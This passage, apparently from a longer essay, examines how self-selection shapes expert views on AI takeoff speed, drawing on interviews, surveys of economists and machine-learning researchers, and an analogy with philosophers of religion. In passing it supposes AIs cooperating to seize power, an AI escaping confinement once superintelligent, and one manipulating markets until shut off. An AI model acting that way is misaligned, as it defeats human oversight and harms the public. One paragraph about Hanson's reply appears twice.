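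### Interviews with 22 skeptics

Skeptics who do not write may still agree to be interviewed. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews with 22 effective altruists who doubted that general AI, leaving aside deliberate misuse, could plausibly lead to human extinction, or who thought their movement overrated AI safety as a cause. The interviews were about extinction risk and priorities, but several of the objections concerned takeoff speed.

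One interviewee thought a fast takeoff was implausible because building advanced AI would require physical resources and human cooperation, so an AI could not "invent itself overnight". Another argued that an AI growing exponentially would need a lot of money, and that somebody would notice it manipulating banks or the stock market and switch it off. Interviewees also pointed to the electricity such a system would use and the time needed to make new chips.

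Others doubted that AI would improve itself at all. One could not think of any approach to machine learning that would lead to self-improvement, and expected it to be too slow for a fast takeoff anyway. Another said that AI gets better at the one thing people train it to do, but doesn't then take over and make itself better at other things. One of them added that even a digital human with 1,000 years to live might not manage to improve itself, because we know too little about the brain.

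These interviews date from the time of GPT-3, and some of the objections are less convincing now. Anthropic reports that AI now writes most of the company's approved code. The objection about physical resources has held up better, since Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, also think a shortage of computing power could prevent one.

The interviewer had noticed in casual conversation that some skeptics held already refuted objections, had not seen the refutations, and had stopped thinking about the subject. Trammell describes the same behaviour, though we have only the interviewer's word that the refutations were convincing. The interviewer had studied AI safety for about 150 hours, believed the risk was substantial, and did not meaningfully change position after the interviews.

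Six in ten interviewees had spent no more than 50 hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety. This fits the idea that skeptics leave early, but the interviewer did not ask worried effective altruists the same question, and many of them may have spent as little time. The other four in ten had spent at least 100 hours and were still skeptical, so lack of exposure does not easily explain their views. A quarter of the group worked or studied in AI or a closely related field.

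The interviewer found these people through Reddit, Facebook and Slack groups for effective altruists, by inviting those who thought concern about AI was overblown. So they were already close to a movement that promotes AI safety. Skeptics with no connection to it are probably harder to find and may have heard even fewer of the arguments.

### Criticism that nobody answers

Hanson is a skeptic who stayed in the debate. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, by Hanania, lists seven pieces that Hanson wrote on AI between 2009 and 2022. Yet Hanania, a political commentator who found Yudkowsky's ideas appealing, did not learn that Hanson and Yudkowsky had been debating AI until about 15 years after the debate began. If a reader this interested can miss Hanson's side for so long, writing at length and for years is not enough to spread a skeptic's arguments.

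In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that he got very little engagement. Yudkowsky had debated him early on, but Hanson said that Yudkowsky and others stopped engaging with critics once they had funding and recognition. He thought they were most eager to answer famous people. When somebody prominent made an offhand remark at a conference, he said, people worried about AI would rush to explain what it had missed, while longer and more thoughtful criticisms went unanswered. If Hanson is right, a newcomer to the debate will mostly see careful replies to offhand objections.

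Hanson returned to the subject in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), where he wrote that others in the debate had not engaged with him for years. Most people who write about AI risk disagree with him, but he suspected that his views might be closer to those of people who had considered working on it and "found better things to do". He also pointed out that far more resources were available to support advocates than skeptics. These are one skeptic's impressions, and he admitted that he had read only a small fraction of recent work and might be missing something.

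His argument in that essay is about takeoff speed, and it adds to his earlier case that progress will come in small steps. By default, he expects AI to develop like other broad technologies such as energy or transport. He expects many competing suppliers to offer similar systems, and abilities to grow no faster than customers can use them. Breakthroughs happen in narrow areas but average out over a wide one, and "mental tasks" is a very wide area. An AI that ran a company or an army might stop obeying its owners, but human managers and generals sometimes do that too, and societies have ways to deal with it.

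A forum discussion of the essay, *Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, shows why people worried about AI may not reply to a skeptic. One commenter had little motivation to engage because Hanson had given his own argument for safety instead of addressing the arguments for danger. The commenter wanted Hanson to read Christiano and others, who worried about AI coups without expecting progress to come in big jumps, and say which of their premises was false.

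The same commenter then criticised the essay at length anyway, arguing that AIs would probably cooperate to seize power once they had a good chance of success. Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. The discussion had moved from takeoff speed to whether AIs would cooperate with one another, which probably could not have happened if each side had kept waiting for the other to read its work first.

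Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but he doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. This moved the discussion from takeoff speed to whether AIs would cooperate with one another. That shift probably could not have happened if each side had kept waiting for the other to read its work first.

Raemon, another commenter on Trammell's post, by contrast became more worried after about four years of reading replies from critics, including Hanson, to the arguments for AI risk, because the critics did not seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for an argument, but thought that selection severely limits how much anyone can learn from it. People who leave the debate after the first round of arguments will misunderstand the third round whether or not it is correct, so we should expect a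 good deal of poor criticism either way. Raemon's observation would be stronger evidence if the critics had studied the later arguments and still failed to answer them.

Bringing the two sides together in public may not be enough. Young, in *Debate experiments*, describes moderating a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts rapid AI progress, and the skeptical computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. The two took a long time to reach their main disagreement. Young thinks debaters have to worry about how they look to the audience, which stops them from admitting mistakes. Asking or paying people to work through the arguments in private avoids that problem.

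### When there are no good critics

People who are worried about AI also complain about the lack of critics. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, a response to Garfinkel's 2018 talk, says "We have no good critics". Its author knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments for existential risk and seriously invested in doing so. Prominent machine-learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments were obviously wrong, so they saw little point in spending time on more than saying so.

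Other participants suggested candidates. Sarah Constantin's analysis of performance trends in AI had made one of them somewhat less worried, but the author replied that longer timelines did not change the picture much. Hanson was also suggested, though one participant found his assumptions so different that it was hard to draw practical conclusions from the disagreement. The author had noticed that critics often start from different premises. For example, some won't put probabilities on future events, or prefer common-sense ethics to weighing consequences.

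One participant said a serious critic should know the arguments in *Superintelligence* well and think about the problem as seriously as if aliens were due to arrive in 30 years. The critic should also expect to defend or revise their criticism after people respond, and still care about it two years later. These demands are reasonable if the aim is to improve the arguments, but someone who thinks the risk is small has little reason to spend years meeting them, so the standard excludes many skeptics.

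Even skeptics who want a long exchange may not get one. A participant who sometimes wrote skeptical pieces about AI doom said it was frustrating that counter-criticism was so hard to get. The person who had drawn up the requirements admitted they had not read much of this work. When they went back to one of the essays, they found an old comment in which they had apologised for not commenting more.

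The same person thought the best criticism from inside the field came from people like Christiano, who roughly accepted the arguments in *Superintelligence* but disagreed about many details. Christiano's disagreement was partly about takeoff speed. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can still think AI is dangerous, and so has more reason to stay in the field than someone who thinks AI is safe. Drop-out may therefore hide doubts about danger more than it hides doubts about fast takeoff.

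The lack of critics may also have a more favourable explanation. One participant argued that the case for existential risk from AI is highly disjunctive, meaning that several separate lines of argument lead to the conclusion and only one has to be right. Anyone who studies the subject closely will then probably find at least one convincing. For example, if three independent arguments each convince 40% of careful readers, 78% will accept at least one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was once a critic and changed his mind. Agreement among people who have studied the question could therefore come from good reasons, even if no skeptics dropped out.

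This explanation works less well for fast takeoff. An AI could become dangerous without a fast takeoff. The author's example was a system that improves gradually while confined and escapes only once it is superintelligent. People could therefore accept the danger after close study without changing their minds about speed. There may be several routes to a fast takeoff, such as a single great breakthrough or AI that automates research, but having a few routes does not make the case convincing when each needs a number of things to go right. The participant who made the disjunctive argument also suspected that too much emphasis on Foom had led some outsiders to dismiss the field because they thought Foom was the only argument.

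One participant in the same discussion asked when a lack of knowledgeable critics should count as substantial evidence for a position. The answer was that it depends on how many people have had reason to look for mistakes. Nobody has published a good criticism of 2 + 2 = 4, and so many people rely on it that someone would almost certainly have found any problem. With a less familiar claim, there may be good objections that nobody has noticed or bothered to write up.

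Suppose an argument has a serious flaw, and each qualified person who examines it has a 10% chance of finding the flaw and publishing it. If 30 people examine the argument independently, the chance that none of them publishes the flaw is about 4%, so silence is good evidence that the argument is sound. If only two people examine it, the chance of silence is 81%, so silence is very weak evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how many qualified people tried to find a flaw, which is far fewer than have heard of the argument. By the author's account, Ng and LeCun would add little to that number, because they dismissed the arguments without examining them in detail.

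### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion shows a similar pattern, and researchers have studied how its specialists came to hold their views. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that about 67% of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey, a large survey of the profession, accept or lean towards atheism. Among specialists in philosophy of religion, about 70% lean towards theism. The essay argues that if anyone is an expert on the existence of God, it is these specialists, since they know the relevant arguments best.

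Philosophers had debated this years earlier. According to *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (exapologist, 2012), they disagreed about whether atheist experts should become less confident because most specialists are theists, and whether everyone else should defer to the specialists. The main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias could explain the theist majority.

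Self-selection could produce a majority of this size fairly easily. At most 33% of the philosophers in the survey are theists. If nobody changed their mind, theists would need to be at least about five times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in religion for 70% of the specialists to be theists. That seems plausible for a subject that many people study because of their faith.

Researchers have to ask specialists about their past to find out whether belief came before specialisation. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed academic philosophers of religion about how factors such as upbringing and education affected their work. The most common reasons they gave for entering the field, such as wanting to understand their own faith better, presupposed religious belief, so many of them were believers before they specialised.

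Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, quotes De Cruz's figures on respondents who later changed their minds. Seventeen people (12.2%) went from religious belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates who had met philosophical objections to theism, and thirteen (9.4%) moved from atheism or agnosticism to belief. Rasmussen points out that most respondents were theists, so more of them had a faith to lose, and the difference may not mean that studying the arguments tends to weaken faith.

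The percentages imply about 139 respondents. If 100 had started as believers, 17% of them would have lost their faith and 33% of the other 39 would have become believers, so the same answers would suggest that study favours belief. De Cruz's survey would also have missed people who lost their faith and moved to another branch of philosophy, and former believers in fast takeoff are hard to find for the same reason.

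Specialists also judge arguments differently from other philosophers. In an earlier survey, De Cruz asked philosophers to rate eight arguments against theism. First Things' *arguments for believers* (2012) quotes her conclusion that religious belief was the main predictor of the ratings, but specialising in philosophy of religion still made a difference after she controlled for belief. Specialists may have learned something from their work, or theists and atheists who already judged the arguments differently from their colleagues may have been more likely to specialise.

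The comparison with takeoff is imperfect. Many people acquire their religion in childhood, before they study arguments for it. Most believers in fast takeoff probably first encountered the idea as teenagers or adults, often through the same arguments that others find unconvincing, so it is harder to separate their belief from their study of the subject. Atheists can also make a career of criticising arguments for God, because universities employ philosophers on both sides, while critics of fast takeoff have fewer such jobs if Hanson is right about where the resources go.

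Rasmussen's point about starting numbers does apply here. If 80 of every 100 people who enter the field expect a fast takeoff, and 15% of each side later change their minds, 12 people will move towards slow takeoff and only three towards fast. The loss of confidence that Garfinkel noticed among effective altruists could have happened this way, even if study was no more likely to change a believer's mind than a skeptic's.

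## The opposite selection among economists

Economists learn about growth mainly from a century in which output in rich countries rose by a few percent a year. That record contains no explosive growth, in which world output grows roughly 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Someone who treats the record as a guide will doubt that AI could cause it. If most of the profession thinks this way, people who disagree may find it hard to publish or may prefer to work elsewhere. Economics could therefore filter out the people whom AI safety attracts.

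Someone could expect a fast takeoff without expecting explosive growth, because AI could go from human-level ability to far beyond it within a year while firms, hospitals and power grids changed much more slowly. Almost all the data on economists' views concerns growth, so it is only indirect evidence of what they think about takeoff speed.

### Training, journals and departures

Economists appeal to history when they doubt explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarizes a survey that ended in February 2026, reports that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2018 survey in which expert economists' median forecast was that the world economy would grow 2% a year from 2010 to 2100.

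These answers show what economists believe and how they defend it. Their training may have produced the belief, but this is conjecture, since students who already trust long-run trends may be more likely to choose economics. Surveys of students before and after their degrees could show which explanation is right.

The evidence about journals is even thinner. Hanson told AI Impacts that academics mainly want to show how impressive they are, and neglect topics that don't let them. But he thought AI risk might suit academics unusually well if it gave them new theorems to prove, as it already had in decision theory. On his account, a mathematical model of explosive growth might do well in economics, but a plain prediction of it would not.

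The publication record also counts against a strong filter on the topic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace the economic literature back to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation by AI could make growth accelerate or even explode. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose working papers economists read widely, issued that paper. The bureau has since issued a review of such models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, due to appear in the *Annual Review of Economics*, and a 2026 paper on when automating AI research would produce explosive growth. So economists can publish on the conditions for explosive growth, but they may still be penalized for saying that those conditions will probably hold. Testing that would require journals' records of the papers they reject.

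Some economists do work at AI organisations. The 2026 paper on self-improvement has nine authors. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill work at METR, which evaluates what advanced AI systems can do, and Trammell divides his time between Stanford and the research group Epoch AI. The other six are at universities. So economists can move to AI organisations, but many can also study the subject from a university. The affiliations don't show why anyone moved. METR may simply have better data, or colleagues who are more interested in the subject.

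Economists who leave for AI organisations would change the share of believers in both groups. Suppose that 20 of 200 economists expect explosive growth, as do 20 of 50 AI specialists. If ten of the economists who expect it move to AI organisations, the share falls from 10% to about 5% among economists and rises from 40% to 50% among AI specialists. The gap grows from 30 points to about 45 without anyone changing their mind.

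### The economists who model explosive growth

The few economists who study explosive growth chose the topic, so they are unrepresentative too. Their best-known results differ mostly because they assume different things about what AI will be able to do.

Daron Acemoglu estimates that the AI adoption he considers realistic in the near term would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he thinks most of the tasks AI can now affect are of low value or hard to automate reliably. Trammell and Korinek ask what would happen if AI could do both production and research. Machines would then build more machines and find the ideas that improve them, and in some of the models Trammell and Korinek review, growth keeps getting faster. In a separate paper about an economy after AGI, Korinek gets productivity growth of more than 18% a year.

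The two Joneses put more weight on what holds research back. In Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, human researchers find new ideas, and earlier discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have mostly become harder to find, so steady growth has needed more and more research effort. Benjamin Jones considers AI that can do only some research tasks. The people doing the rest then limit the pace of research, and extra computing power helps less and less.

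Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, observe that Acemoglu's skepticism and Trammell and Korinek's optimism are partly compatible, because all three agree on the economic mechanisms but apply them to very different kinds of AI. Trammell and Korinek show that explosive growth is possible under certain assumptions, but an economist can show this without expecting the assumptions to come true. It would therefore be a mistake to treat these papers as predictions for or against explosive growth.

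The group is also small. Trammell and Basil Halperin co-wrote both the survey by Karger and colleagues and the paper on self-improvement, and Halperin and Korinek wrote the 2026 paper on automating AI research with two others. Counting the papers that reach similar conclusions may therefore overstate the number of independent opinions behind them. We can't tell from this overlap whether the authors expected explosive growth before they began to study it. To find out, someone would have to ask them, as De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had entered their field.

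Self-selection could also bring in committed skeptics, since economists who think the claims about AI are badly exaggerated have a reason to write about them. The published work would then come mostly from economists with strong views in either direction.

### A survey that asked both groups

Karger and colleagues put the same questions to economists and AI specialists between October 2025 and February 2026. They chose economists who had published on AI or on growth and technology, speakers at conferences on AI and the economy, staff of the top 100 economics institutions, and well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. The AI specialists came from companies that develop or apply the most advanced models and from American think tanks and research institutions that work on AI policy.

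The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (about 3%) completed the survey. After removing people who did not fit the target groups, they had 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff and 25 AI policy specialists. They paid experts $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average. With a response rate this low, the sample could be heavily biased, but the rate alone doesn't show that it is.

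The economists who responded were younger, less experienced and more often European than those on the researchers' list, and they had published less in leading journals. People who work on AI made up about 22% of the list but 35% of respondents, while the share of well-known economists was 11% on the list and 3% (two people) among respondents. If the profession does penalise extravagant claims, the most established economists probably share its norms most fully, and we learn little about them from the survey. Karger and colleagues weighted answers to correct for experience and continent, which slightly lowered the economists' growth forecasts. They did not reweight the AI specialists' answers because there were too few.

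Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days.

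Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their total of 61.4% for moderate or rapid progress was close to the AI specialists' 62%. This suggests that economics does not filter out everyone who takes AI seriously, though these were economists willing to spend a day on the questions. The AI specialists disagreed widely among themselves, and the middle half gave the slow scenario anywhere from 16.5% to 60%.

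Karger and colleagues then asked for forecasts of US economic growth, first without any assumption about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario had come true. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | 2025–2029, no assumption | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, no assumption | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
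| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Another survey, by the Clark Center in 2025, asked leading economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Most agreed that it would increase productivity but were unsure by how much.

### When both groups assume very capable AI

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of published growth forecasts to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists do not. This explanation seems incomplete, because the two groups should then agree once both assume very capable AI, but in the survey by Karger and colleagues they disagreed more. For the late 2040s, the gap between their median growth forecasts widened from 0.5 percentage points with no assumption to 1.8 points in the rapid scenario.

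Both groups were very uncertain in that scenario. The typical economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% growth, and the typical AI specialist gave 2.3% to 9.3%. Even the upper ends of these ranges are far below explosive growth, though some AI specialists forecast more than 10% a year. Karger and colleagues found that differences between the groups were small compared with disagreement within them.

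Karger and colleagues also found that only 5.2% of the variance in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement about what AI will be able to do, a result quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The rest came from different forecasts within the same capability scenario. They present this result as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that experts mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive.

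That conclusion may go too far. The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but don't cover the next 20 years. Two people can both accept the rapid scenario and still disagree about whether AI will then improve slowly or quickly far surpass people, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about economic effects. Economists and AI specialists differ by only 0.4 points for the years up to 2029, which the scenario covers, but by more than four times as much for the late 2040s. Some of the increase may come from disagreement about takeoff, though any difference in outlook has more time to show over 20 years than over five.

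In the rapid scenario, both groups' median forecast for total factor productivity growth in the late 2040s is 2.5% a year. This is growth that does not come from using more workers or more capital. The two groups also expect similar shares of adults to be in the workforce in 2050, 55% and 54%. So the AI specialists' higher GDP forecast may depend on much more investment in machines and data centres, as in the models where machines build more machines. Respondents may also have answered each question separately, without checking that their forecasts were consistent.

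The survey did not ask how long takeoff would last, and an expert could forecast 3.5% growth while expecting either a fast or a slow takeoff.

### Feedback loops in AI research

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI already speeds up AI research enough that progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the computing power used for training stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it is closer to the question of takeoff speed.

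Their test multiplies three quantities. The first is how much the efficiency of AI algorithms improves as research effort grows. They set this at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year recently. The second is how much more capable AI becomes as its algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks, and find that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point increases effective research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1, so each point would have to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

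There is almost no direct evidence on the third quantity, so they make a rough estimate. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points on the index. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. If the whole productivity gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well short of the 15% threshold.

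With these figures, an improvement in algorithms would make AI more capable and research more effective, leading to a further improvement about 56% as large. Each later improvement would be smaller still, and the effect would fade. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same period, rather than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate, which would put AI research even further below the threshold.

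But 9% is an average, and the effect is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger, and that such acceleration could come in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

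This is compatible with the higher returns to research that Chan and colleagues cite. They considered what would happen once AI had taken over all AI research, whereas the 9% applies to a period when people still did much of it.

An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve, and further progress would depend on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. AI research would then accelerate while economic output hardly changed, and we could learn very little about the acceleration from economists' growth forecasts.

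The researchers' connections to AI organisations make their conclusion more informative in one respect. METR supported the project financially, and people who choose to study self-improvement probably take the idea more seriously than most economists do. Despite this leaning, the researchers found that the loops are still too weak.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Many economists would reply that they doubt explosive growth because of what they know, not because of selection. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' most common reason was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some added that progress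 elsewhere in the economy helps less where human labour is the bottleneck.

Recent data on adoption support the economists. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

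The economists gave AI about the same chance of substantial progress as the AI specialists did, and they raised their growth forecasts when they assumed that progress would be rapid. This is good evidence against the claim that economists have failed to think about AI. Their reasons are also specific enough to check. If firms adopt AI much faster than they adopted computers, the argument from slow adoption will be much weaker.

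The argument from earlier technologies is less convincing in the rapid scenario. Electricity took decades partly because people had to redesign factories around it. If AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, as that scenario assumes, it could do much of the redesigning itself. Regulation, construction times and public resistance would still slow things down, but earlier technologies are a weaker guide to how much.

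Slow adoption also affects economic growth more than takeoff, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or car factories to adopt it. Shortages of computing power, however, can slow the research itself. The wider economy matters too, since somebody has to pay for the chips. Halperin has argued that productivity may not grow fast enough to support ever larger investment in AI.

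None of this rules out selection. Economists would give the same reasons whether they learned about bottlenecks from their work or chose economics because they already tended to notice them.

### Hanson's challenge

When Asya Bergal interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts in 2019, she remarked that AI safety researchers' arguments about how dangerous AI was likely to be looked much more economic than technical. Hanson replied that people with good economic arguments should take them to economists for criticism. Bergal thought the real obstacle was that the arguments existed only vaguely in people's heads, and that nobody claimed to have a model that was fully worked out.

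That obstacle has largely gone, because economists can now read formal models of explosive growth and of AI that speeds up its own research, and see which assumptions matter. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need from AI companies to test theirs, such as each company's spending on researchers, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Economists have also raised their own objections, including Benjamin Jones's point about the research tasks that AI cannot do.

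The criticism Hanson asked for has only partly happened. Much of the recent work comes from economists who were already interested in the subject, and a few of them are authors on several of the papers. When Karger and colleagues offered thousands of experts $100 an hour to think about AI's effects, about 97% did not complete the survey. Some were surely just busy. Still, a model that only interested economists have examined has passed a weaker test than one also examined by economists who did not choose the topic, such as referees or members of a randomly chosen panel.

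## Machine-learning researchers: who is in the field and who answers surveys

Like AI safety researchers and economists, machine-learning researchers chose their field, and most of them don't answer surveys, so the opinions surveys collect from them may not be a neutral check on everyone else's. They can look neutral because machine-learning researchers build the systems whose future is in dispute, and most of them belong to neither AI safety nor economics. When Filan asked Grace why she had surveyed them, she said that people often want to show that an idea about AI isn't crazy, and that a survey of many researchers does this better than a blog post listing several.

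### Why people enter machine learning, and why some leave

Some people enter machine learning because they expect great things of AI. This skews the field's forecasts towards early dates, and probably also raises its average credence in fast takeoff. The effect on takeoff is probably weaker, because someone can expect AI to transform the world but think this will take several decades.

People who think AI is very dangerous may avoid the field or leave it, which would lower the field's average estimate of the danger. This would lower the average credence in fast takeoff only if people who fear AI are also more likely to expect fast takeoff. Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the industry had not grasped what was at stake in the rush towards superintelligence.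 Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers often choose their words to sound sensible in the press, while he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, the field's public statements understate how worried its members are.

Some worried researchers stay at AI labs, and others leave. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site Smartmania, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed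 real government oversight. We can't tell from these interviews whether staying or leaving is more common. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and acknowledges that most of those who agreed had something to say and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

In 2016, departures from machine learning to AI safety were probably too few to change survey averages much. Garfinkel estimated that the safety field had fewer than a hundred people even in 2018. If 100 such people had instead joined the 1,634 machine-learning authors whom Grace's team contacted in 2016, and each had given a fast takeoff an 80% probability, they would have raised a hypothetical average of 20% to only about 23%. The safety field has grown since then, so the effect could be larger now.

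Some researchers may stay in mainstream machine learning because they think the dangers of advanced AI are a real problem but one that can wait. In the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but only 8% thought working on that problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in the field, and 63% thought it was less valuable.

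Working in the field may also change researchers' minds. Those whose systems keep failing in silly ways may come to doubt that AI will suddenly surpass humans. This would lower credence in fast takeoff through learning rather than selection. But researchers also see progress firsthand. In 2016, 67% of survey respondents said machine learning had advanced faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% said the opposite. Although the typical career had lasted just six years, these answers make it doubtful that working closely with AI mainly makes people more skeptical.

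AI researchers' careers depend on the field's reputation, and concern for it discourages them from talking publicly about fast takeoff. AI began in the 1950s with promises of general human-level intelligence within a few decades, and most researchers later turned to narrower problems. Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Vincent Müller, found that even the phrase "human-level intelligence" met resistance, and they avoided it in their questionnaire for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). A researcher who publicly predicts an intelligence explosion may remind colleagues of those early promises, and predicting a catastrophe may make the whole field look reckless. Researchers at companies that raise money on the promise of AI can have the opposite incentive. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of what she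 says because the laboratory pays her.

Researchers' impressions of their colleagues are a poor guide to the combined result of these selection effects. In the 2016 survey, respondents disagreed widely about when human-level AI would arrive, yet many thought most other researchers agreed with them.

### Four groups and their views on takeoff

Müller and Bostrom are among the few who have asked about takeoff speed. In 2012 and 2013, they invited about 550 people from four groups to take their survey: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most cited living authors in AI.

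The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point, then give the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within 30 years. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Answered | Response rate | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
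|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

All four groups thought a fast takeoff unlikely. A fast takeoff takes less than two years, so a consistent respondent would give it no more than these probabilities, and perhaps much less.

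The groups disagreed far more about the next 30 years. People at the general intelligence conferences wanted AI researchers to return to the field's original goal, so their higher expectations aren't surprising. They made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences and thought that response rates partly reflected whether people knew who was asking.

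By a rough calculation, the uneven response raised the overall estimates. The average of the four groups' medians for 30 years is 70% if each group is weighted by how many of its members answered, and 62% if it is weighted by how many were invited. The same change in weighting lowers the two-year figure from 10.5% to 7.8%. This corrects only for differences between groups. Within each group, the people who answered may still have differed from those who didn't.

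On average, participants in the general intelligence conferences gave a 24% probability that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an existential catastrophe, while the most cited authors gave 8%. So in this survey, the group that gave fast takeoff the highest probability was also the most worried. The argument that worried people avoid machine learning depends on this link between expecting fast takeoff and being worried.

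Some skeptics answered surveys but were left out of the averages. When Müller and Bostrom asked by what year high-level machine intelligence would have a 90% probability of existing, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", and seven did so for a 50% probability. Excluding these answers makes the published median and mean dates somewhat earlier. On the takeoff question, respondents who thought such AI impossible had to say how quickly it would improve once it existed.

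The results of earlier polls depended even more on who attended. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which many prominent AI researchers attended, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said never, and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. Three years later, 21 participants in a conference on general intelligence put a 50% chance on AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The two polls asked different questions about timelines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

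### Dreyfus's refusal and three late replies

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since at least the early 1970s, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. They had invited him along with the other participants in the philosophy and theory conference, where he had given a keynote talk. He replied that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire" and that even writing one was "a waste of time". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all previous work in AI.

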